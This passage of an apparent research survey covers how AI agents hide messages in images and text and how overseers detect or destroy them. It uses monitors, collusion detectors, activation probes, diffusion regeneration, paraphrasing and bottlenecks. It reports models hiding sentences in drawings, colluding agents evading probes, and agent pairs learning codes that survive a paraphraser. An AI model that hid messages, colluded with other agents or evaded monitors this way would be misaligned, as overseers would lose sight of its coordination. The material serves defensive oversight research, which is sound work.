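The hiding method is also easy to repair. Levecque and colleagues multiplied each set of starting numbers by a random factor, so that their distance from zero varied as it does in ordinary pictures. The test's error returned to almost 50%, and the receiver still recovered about 97.5% of the bits.

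Bauer and colleagues likewise found that earlier diffusion methods were easy to break because they changed the distribution of the starting latents, and proposed a replacement that leaves it unchanged. A designer's claim that a method is undetectable therefore means little if it was tested only on the finished pixels. But a monitor that relies on one flaw can become useless once the sender switches to an improved method.

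### Messages in the content of a drawing

Pixel statistics don't help detect the sentences that Claude Fable 5.1 hid in drawings of skylines. The browser draws each building exactly as the SVG code specifies, so no pixels have been altered. A skyline with different building heights would look just as normal, and there is no original to compare it with.

A monitor model that is told to look for a hidden message may still find it. The readers in the experiment by Kezin and colleagues had the same task, and GPT-6 Astra's success with Fable's drawings shows that the monitor doesn't have to be a copy of the sender. The monitor's false-alarm rate is unknown because every drawing in the experiment contained a message.

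A decoded message is at least easier to check than a suspicion score. If 4,000 of the 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter strings are English words, a random row of four buildings will spell a word about once in 114 attempts, so a monitor that tries many ways of converting heights into letters will sometimes find one by accident. But it is practically impossible for 40 stars to spell a grammatical sentence by chance. This check wouldn't work on an encrypted message, because the correctly extracted letters would look as random as a false reading.

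The drawing's source code gives the monitor exact positions and sizes, which it would otherwise have to measure from the image. The sentence hidden in Fable's night sky uses 14 different letters plus the space, so its 40 stars are at only 15 different heights. A program that scattered 40 stars at random over 200 possible heights would use about 36 different heights on average. A monitor could flag the drawing for these repeated heights without decoding the message.

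The sender could shift each star slightly to hide the pattern, but this would make the message harder to read. Kezin and colleagues did not give their readers the code, so no one has tested how much it would help a monitor.

The source code that draws an image can also contain messages that never appear in the picture, for example in comments or behind other shapes, so a monitor should read the code even if the drawing looks harmless. An overseer who runs the sending agent can log the code, but one who receives only a finished picture from another company's agent has to measure the image instead.

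### What the agents do afterwards

A monitor can also look for actions that are more coordinated than they should be, regardless of how the agents hide their messages. Research on this is at an early stage, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes collusion between agents as severely under-studied.

In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) designs a detector for platforms where agents from several companies meet and no company can inspect another's models. For example, agents might bid for contracts on behalf of competing suppliers. Some could secretly agree on who wins each round and signal it through the phrasing or timing of their bids, even though each bid looks reasonable by itself.

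The detector analyzes messages, timing and tool calls. Its main measure is mutual information, which is how much an agent's output *X* reveals about an outcome *Y*, such as the winner of a round. It is zero if knowing *X* doesn't help predict *Y*.

Another test shuffles the agents' names many times and compares the real record with the shuffled ones. If *g* is the statistic for the real record, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the shuffled records, the result is

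*z* = (*g* − μ) ÷ σ

Suppose *g* measures how regularly the suppliers take turns winning. If the real record scores 9 and the shuffled ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, *z* is about 3.3, which would rarely happen by chance. The detector combines *z* with the other evidence and uses records of honest agents to set its threshold.

The detector needs many comparable rounds with known outcomes. Ghanem has not yet measured its accuracy, and the paper's results tables contain placeholder values. Ghanem plans to test the detector against agents that keep changing their code to avoid detection.

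Ghanem also derives a limit for any detector of this kind. Let ε be the relative entropy between honest and colluding records, calculated with natural logarithms. At a false-alarm rate of α, the share of collusion that a monitor catches is at most

α + √(ε ÷ 2)

If ε is 0.005, the square-root term is 0.05, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate has a detection rate of at most 6%. If it has access to only a quarter of the colluding agents' messages, the square-root term halves and the limit falls to 3.5%.

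Agents may stay below such a limit because they often need to send very little. For example, naming the winner of a tender takes only a few bits. Agents can also spread a message over several sessions, so a monitor that starts over each session never collects enough evidence. Ghanem suggests giving agents stable identities, which would let a monitor combine their records across sessions.

Pictures add another complication because agents are supposed to react to them. If one agent sends a photo of a damaged pallet and another rejects the delivery, the picture predicts the action without any hidden message. The monitor has to check whether features that should not matter, such as the number of clouds, also predict the action. If it tests 1,000 unrelated features at a false-alarm rate of 1% each, it will find about ten apparent codes by chance and will have to test them again on new pictures.

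### Looking inside the agents

A developer can also examine an agent's activations, the numbers its network computes between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to infer something from these numbers, such as whether the agent is colluding. It doesn't need to decode the agents' messages.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents secretly worked together. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which colluding agents counted cards and shared information through public signals. The best method of combining the agents' scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. When given no examples, models that read only the transcripts could not distinguish colluding games from honest ones. Even when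 given examples from the committee discussions, Claude Sonnet detected only 11 of 20 colluding games.

Mohsin and Rahman found that a probe could succeed on this kind of test just by recognising the instruction to collude, since all the colluding agents had received it and none of the honest ones had. They ran 2,500 committee discussions that included agents given the same instruction plus a note that they had declined it. A probe trained in the published way could not tell these agents from colluders (AUC 0.46).

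The researchers then trained a stronger probe on data that also included refusers. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the committee voted, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input and recomputed the activations, the probe could barely separate colluders from refusers.

They trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to join, so this probe could not rely on the instruction. The table gives the AUC of both probes.

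| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction and private messages removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that chose not to | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents trained to collude and agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The activations therefore contain some information about the agent's decision, but not enough for a dependable alarm. The best version of the free-choice probe caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and training it on more examples of agents that joined did not help.

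In the last comparison in the table, the agents learned their goal through training, and their prompts did not tell them to collude. The probe trained on instructed agents had an AUC of 0.995, but at its original threshold it raised false alarms in 21% of the groups trained on honest replies. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms, but it caught only 14% of the groups trained to collude.

Agents can also make detection harder. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold could recover much of this loss.

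It is less clear whether probes can detect collusion that nobody requested. Rose and colleagues found that their probes transferred only partially to such cases. In one set of 229 colluding episodes, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcript only twice, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had little evidence to use. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on records from another study in which agents colluded openly without instructions. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUC of 0.89 on those records, because the agents discussed their plans in plain language.

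These experiments used text, so their results may not carry over to agents that exchange images. Probes also require access to the activations of every agent they monitor. Developers have this access for their own models but not for each other's, and companies that use the models through an API normally don't have it.

A probe that mainly recognises instructions could still be useful when an attacker has planted an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman suggest using it where the monitor can't see the instruction. For example, if an attacker hid a command to collude in an image, the probe might detect the command's effect on the agent even though the monitor had found nothing suspicious in the image.

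## Removing hidden messages by re-encoding and paraphrasing

An overseer who can't tell which images carry a hidden message can alter all of them instead. Suppose again that a company's agents exchange a million images a day, 100 of which carry a message. A treatment that destroys nine in ten messages would stop about 90 of them, and nobody would have to work through thousands of false alarms. But it would also alter the other 999,900 images.

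The table ranks the treatments by how much of the picture they replace.

| Treatment | Messages it usually destroys | Messages that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, resizing or added noise | Overwritten last digits and other faint, fine detail | Robust watermarks, shifts in a latent, visible features such as building heights |
| Regeneration by an autoencoder or diffusion model | Most small changes to the pixels | Large changes, the layout of the picture |
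| Redrawing from a short description | Everything the description leaves out | The subject and any other choice that the description records |

### Removal without detection

A sanitiser is a program that destroys hidden data in an image while keeping the picture. *SUDS* (Robinette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one built from an autoencoder, which squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The researchers trained it on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, none of which contained hidden data.

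They then hid one digit inside another in 10,000 test pictures, using three methods. One overwrote the last bits of the pixel values, and the other two used neural networks. SUDS made the hidden digit unreadable for all three methods. Random noise, with a typical strength of about 5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, did so for only one.

SUDS could not detect any of the three methods because pictures with and without a hidden digit produced practically the same lists of numbers. The sanitiser works for the same reason. If the list leaves out the difference between a cover image and a stego image, the rebuilt picture can't contain it.

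Another test used a neural network as the receiver. The researchers trained a classifier on data in which 40% of the images hid a second digit and were labeled with that digit. The classifier then output the hidden digit for 93.3% of new stego images. When SUDS processed the images first, this rate fell to 0.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.0% to 97.2%.

Handwritten digits are about the easiest pictures there are. SUDS also removed hidden pictures from small colour photographs, but it visibly damaged the photographs.

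### Compression, resizing and noise

The lightest treatment is to save the picture as a new file, which removes messages stored outside the image data. Open ICDR, a system for JPEG files, removes metadata and other non-image data and also alters the pixels, according to *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025). The equivalent for an SVG drawing is to render it as pixels and discard the code, including any comments or covered shapes.

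JPEG compression destroys messages hidden in the last binary digits, but not robust watermarks or strong shifts in a latent. Changing the file format doesn't help much against watermarks either. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes modern watermarks as surviving both format conversion and recompression.

Compression is still worth applying because it limits how much a sender can hide. A sender who has to switch from overwriting the last bit of each color value to a robust method like PixelSeal can hide only 256 bits in a 512 by 512 image, instead of 786,432.

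Shrinking a picture can reveal hidden text, so resizing could deliver the message unless the overseer inspects the smaller version before passing it on.

### Regenerating the picture

Regeneration adds noise to a picture, which overwhelms the hidden signal along with some fine detail. A model trained on ordinary pictures then reconstructs a clean version, restoring what such pictures normally contain but not the message.

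Robinette, Moyer and Johnson (2023), in *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model in this way as a successor to SUDS. They took 1,000 pairs of small colour photographs, hid one of each pair inside the other, and compared several treatments. In the table, the first number in each cell is the correlation between the treated picture and the original cover, and the second is the correlation between the recovered secret and the real one. A correlation of 1 means the two are identical. They counted a treatment as successful if the first number was at least 0.95 and the second at most 0.30.

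| Treatment | Secret in the last digits | Network that adapts its pattern to the cover | Network that uses one pattern for any cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Noise added to the pixels | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.39 |
| Noise added to the frequencies | 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.82 |
| SUDS | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.94 / 0.04 |
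| Diffusion model | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.95 / 0.25 | 0.97 / 0.04 |

Only the diffusion model succeeded in every column. Noise alone degraded the pictures more and left the secrets of both networks partly recoverable. The diffusion model also narrowly passed the test against PRIS, a hiding method designed to withstand JPEG compression, with a correlation of 0.30 for the secret.

The noise is responsible for most of the removal. When the researchers skipped it and had the model clean the picture directly, the secret often survived. A boat in one of the hidden photos remained visible when they added very little noise, but the maximum amount blurred the treated picture. Treating a picture of only 128 by 128 pixels took about two seconds, so treating a million a day would require about 23 machines running continuously.

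A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that nothing gets through. The senders in this experiment tried to transmit a whole photograph. A sender with only a single bit to transmit could repeat it across the entire hidden picture, and the receiver might recover it from a weak trace by averaging the copies.

### Why attacks on watermarks help the overseer

Much of the evidence on regeneration comes from attempts to defeat watermarks, which are meant to survive hostile editing of the image. An overseer who wants to destroy hidden messages is in the same position as someone attacking a watermark, so a method that ruins watermarks is a potential defence against covert communication.

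Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, attacked four watermarking methods on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. They regenerated the images with two autoencoders and with Stable Diffusion, without knowing how the watermarks worked. This removed more than 99% of the watermarks for three of the four methods. The diffusion model kept the images sharper than the autoencoders, which blurred them somewhat.

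StegaStamp was the exception, and only a diffusion model with a lot of noise could remove it. StegaStamp also changes the picture much more, typically shifting a colour value by nearly 10 steps in these tests, compared with 2 to 3 for the other three.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the size of the change matters for any possible detector. Let Δ be the size of the whole change that the watermark makes, σ the strength of the added noise, and *L* the factor by which converting the picture to a latent stretches or shrinks the change. At a false-alarm rate of α, a detector must miss at least this share of the marked images:

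Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − *L*Δ ÷ σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. If *L*Δ is half as large as σ, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% misses at least 96.6% of the marks. If the watermark makes a change ten times as large, that guaranteed minimum falls to 0.4%, which is too low to be useful.

The guarantee requires a lot of noise because Δ measures the change to the whole picture, while σ is the noise in each separate number. If a mark shifts all 786,432 colour values by one step, Δ is √786,432, or about 887 steps. Noise of that strength, applied directly to pixels that range only from 0 to 255, would damage the picture beyond repair. Much weaker noise works in practice because real decoders are far from ideal. The proof shows why small changes are easier to remove, but the experiments are a better guide to how much noise is needed.

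Removing a watermark is also easier than stopping a sender from communicating. In these tests, a 32-bit watermark counted as removed if the decoder got fewer than 23 bits right; guessing would get 16 on average. If a decoder typically got 22 right, the watermark would count as removed, but a sender with a good error-correcting code could in theory still get about 3 bits through per image. An overseer should therefore measure how much information can still get through, not just whether the watermark counts as removed.

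Later results are mixed. The winner of a watermark-removal competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 used regeneration to remove various watermarks while preserving image quality, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. But one 2026 watermarking method keeps its advantage over PixelSeal even against diffusion models. Whether regeneration works depends on the hiding method and the amount of noise, so an overseer can't assume that one setting will remove every hidden message.

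The choice of regenerating model also matters. The covert channel in *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* depends on the message surviving Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so passing the image through that autoencoder again without added noise would probably leave the message mostly intact. Using an unrelated autoencoder or adding noise should be more likely to remove it, although how much noise this channel can withstand during regeneration is an open question.

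### Replacing the picture with another good one

Regeneration is meant to produce something close to the original, but the overseer doesn't always need a close match. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that someone who wants to remove a watermark from an essay can use any other essay that would earn the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase.

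The method changes a small part of the output at random, keeps the change if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats this many times. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality and that small changes that preserve quality can lead from one good output to the others. After enough changes, the result depends on the task but no longer on the starting point. Only a small share of all good outputs can count as watermarked, since otherwise the detector would constantly raise false alarms, so the final output almost certainly isn't one of them.

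The researchers tested this method on three text watermarks. Detector scores for marked text fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above normal to 0.7–1.6, the highest of which is just below a common threshold for flagging a text. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals, averaging about −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also removed two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

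The same argument applies to covert messages. If the final picture no longer depends on the one the agent sent, it can't contain the agent's message. But an overseer who stops altering the picture too early leaves part of the message in place, and one who doesn't know what the picture is for can't judge its quality.

When a task has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format, the overseer can't replace the output, but the sender can't hide a message in it either, because it has no other good answer to choose. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea in a thought experiment where a prompt has *N* good answers. Adding an arbitrary condition that only one answer in *N* meets would leave about one acceptable answer. Similarly, an overseer could fix details that don't matter to the user. If company rules dictate the height of each building in a decorative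 skyline, the sender can't use the heights to encode a message.

### Messages in the layout

Compression and regeneration tend to preserve a message that is in the content of a picture, because they are designed to preserve content. Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring, a watermark that affects the overall composition of a generated picture, resisted their attack.

Robinette and Johnson (2025), in *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation*, examined a very simple message of this kind. An orange box in one of four positions stood for a meeting time, so each picture carried 2 bits. They note that regenerating the image does not remove such a message. Their program instead found the box, painted over it and drew a new one in a different position. In 1,000 test images, this reduced the share of correct readings from 100% to 0%.

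For the overseer, a receiver accuracy of 25% would be better than zero. The program always moved the box, so a receiver who knew this could rule out the position shown and gain 2 − log₂ 3, or about 0.4, bits of information. If the program chose at random among all four positions, including the original, the receiver would be right 25% of the time and learn nothing. The program's designers had also trained it to find the box that carried the message, an advantage overseers usually lack.

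The skylines in which Claude Fable 5.1 hid sentences are a more complicated version of the same thing. Most of these messages survived a screenshot when Kezin and colleagues tested them, but what follows about harsher treatments is inferred from how the messages work, not from tests.

Suppose each building's height in a picture stands for a letter or a space, and the 27 possible heights are 10 pixels apart. JPEG compression might blur the edge of a roof by a pixel or two, but it doesn't move the roof, so the letters should remain readable. They should also survive shrinking the picture to half its width and height, which leaves 5 pixels between heights. At a tenth of the width and height, the gap is one pixel, and many letters would be hard to tell apart. Regenerating the picture with little noise should leave the roofs roughly where they are, while heavy noise could shift them or replace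 whole buildings.

Redrawing should destroy the sentence. A captioning model might describe the picture as "a city skyline at night under a crescent moon", and an image generator would draw a new skyline from that caption. The caption doesn't give the buildings' heights, so the generator would have to produce new ones. Redrawing would also defeat a sender who chose among several drafts by some visible feature, unless the caption mentions that feature.

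The description has to be short, and the overseer has to control it. A caption that lists the height of every building or transcribes faint text in the image would carry the hidden message into the new picture. The overseer should also supply the random numbers used to generate the new picture, because otherwise an agent with access to the generator could put a message back in.

### What paraphrasing does to text

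Overseers can have another model paraphrase each written message, which is a close equivalent to redrawing an image. Researchers have tested paraphrasing much more thoroughly than redrawing.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, ran an early test of whether paraphrasing removes hidden messages. They built several hiding schemes, most of them using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the results. Some schemes hid several bits in an answer without making it noticeably worse. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

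Paraphrasing kept most of the quality of solutions to mathematics problems, but for open-ended requests it reduced the rate at which a judge preferred the answers by 8%.

Roger and Greenblatt also explain how a long message can slip through now and then. Suppose a sender puts an *n*-bit message into something like an invented acronym, which a paraphraser may take for a real one and leave alone. If the receiver and the paraphraser each notice the message with probability *q*, independently of each other, the message gets through when only the receiver notices it. The average payload is then

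*n* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

With 30 bits and *q* = 1/2, this comes to 7.5 bits. A more perceptive paraphraser helps only if the receiver doesn't improve equally. Rejecting suspicious-looking answers helped against the acronyms, but a version of the scheme designed to avoid suspicion still got 2 bits through on average.

Some content is hard to paraphrase even when the paraphraser understands it. The paraphraser may be unable to find an equally good example, or to determine whether two steps in a program can be safely swapped. A stronger paraphraser could help, but it might also be able to read the hidden message and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt therefore assume that a trustworthy paraphraser will be weaker than the model it checks.

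Their schemes hid information mainly in wording. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) hid it in the way a model reasons. Each step of a written solution encoded one bit by including or omitting a certain kind of reasoning, for about 4 to 6 bits per solution. A paraphraser that preserves meaning tends to preserve these reasoning patterns too. On four open models and two sets of problems, these messages survived ordinary paraphrasing more often than messages that used keywords, by 35.8 percentage points in one case.

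When Zhou and May told the paraphraser which kind of reasoning to flatten, the share of messages that arrived intact was 58 to 72 percentage points lower than with ordinary paraphrasing. As with the moving box, the overseer has to know roughly what the code uses. The sender and receiver also had the code in advance, and the study didn't test whether a monitor would have noticed anything odd.

### Agents that learn despite the paraphraser

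Paraphrasing easily disrupts a hidden message that was not designed to survive it. Dineen and colleagues tested this case and a harder one, using the game in which a sender secretly reveals which of four network connections is malicious. After ten pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had developed their codes, a separate Sol agent rewrote the senders' final updates. The receivers' accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

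Part of this drop could come from rewrites that changed the facts as well as the wording. The researchers judged only 28 of the 160 rewrites to be faithful versions of accurate updates. Rewriting disrupted the codes even in those 28 cases: the receivers were right all 28 times before it and 12 times after.

The researchers then started three new games in which the paraphraser rewrote every update from the first round. All three pairs still developed a code. They learned more slowly than matching pairs without a paraphraser, but reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% after 60 rounds, compared with 100% for each matching pair. Some of the rewrites changed the facts, for example by saying that somebody was actively reviewing logs when the original said only that the logs were available.

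The agents didn't need to know how the paraphraser worked, because they learned from feedback when a guess was right and could settle on differences that tended to survive paraphrasing. Three games are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that testing a defence on finished codes can make it look much better than it is. Dineen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Mathew and colleagues as evidence that hiding strategies can survive paraphrasing when they are optimised against it.

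The same could happen with images. In its standard version, SUDS reduces a picture to 128 numbers. If each number can take 256 distinguishable values, together they can hold 128 × 8 = 1,024 bits, four times the payload of PixelSeal. SUDS removed the messages in its tests because the senders had put them in detail that it discards, not because it lacked room for them. A sender that learned which features SUDS keeps could hide messages in those instead.

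### What fits through a bottleneck

Only a limit on the total amount of information works against every sender, including one that adapts. If all communication has to pass through a step with *N* possible outputs, the receiver can get at most log₂ *N* bits each time, however capable it is.

Suppose that an agent may not send pictures at all. It fills in a form with five fields, such as the object, its colour, the viewing angle, the background and the lighting, and each field offers eight options. A program outside the agent's control then draws the picture, using its own random numbers. The number of possible forms is

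8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 = 2¹⁵

so each picture carries at most 15 bits of the agent's choosing. The 190-bit sentence that Fable hid in a row of stars would take 13 pictures. An essay of 3,000 characters, at 4.75 bits each, would take 950, or perhaps a few hundred with good compression.

Fifteen bits are enough to tell an agent which of 32,768 plans to act on, if the agents already share those plans. A bottleneck therefore does much more to stop agents from leaking long documents than to stop them from coordinating.

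The overseer can reduce the 15 bits further. If a client has ordered a red shoe on a white background, the order fixes three of the five fields. An overseer who checks those three leaves the agent two free choices, or 6 bits. If the program fills in the other two fields at random, the form conveys nothing beyond the order. The agent could still signal through the timing or number of its requests, which the form doesn't limit.

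A short caption is a less reliable bottleneck than a form. Twenty words from a 1,000-word vocabulary could in theory carry 20 × log₂ 1,000, or about 199 bits, slightly more than the row of stars. A sender would find it very hard to control every word of someone else's caption by choosing what to draw, but nothing rules it out in principle.

### The cost to legitimate use

Re-encoding and paraphrasing are best suited to decorative pictures, such as a night skyline, because a similar picture would usually serve just as well. They are poorly suited to images whose exact details the user needs, and a sender can hide a message in those details.

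A chart redrawn from a caption such as "sales rose in spring" would lose the sales figures. The overseer could instead have the agent supply the figures as a table and let a trusted program draw the chart. The last digits of these numbers can still contain a message, so it helps to round them. Rounding twelve values from four digits to two removes up to 12 × log₂ 100, or about 80 bits, but it isn't an option when the user needs the exact values.

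Regenerating a screenshot may change letters in small print. A program could instead extract the text and render it again in a standard font. This would remove anything hidden in the pixels or spacing, but any message hidden in the wording would remain.

Medical images are the least suited to this treatment, because a diffusion model reconstructs what a picture of that kind usually looks like and might smooth away a small tumour or add a feature that isn't there. This is a general weakness of using generative models to fill in pictures. Robinette and Johnson's program sometimes added text where it had removed a watermark, and in one picture it put a dog on a baseball field. It is safer to send the original scan directly from the scanner to the system that needs it, so that no agent can alter it.

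Sanitising can also remove marks the overseer wants to keep. A regenerated picture may lose the watermark that identifies it as AI-generated, because the treatment doesn't distinguish authorised hidden data from other hidden data. The overseer would have to record such marks beforehand and add them back afterwards.
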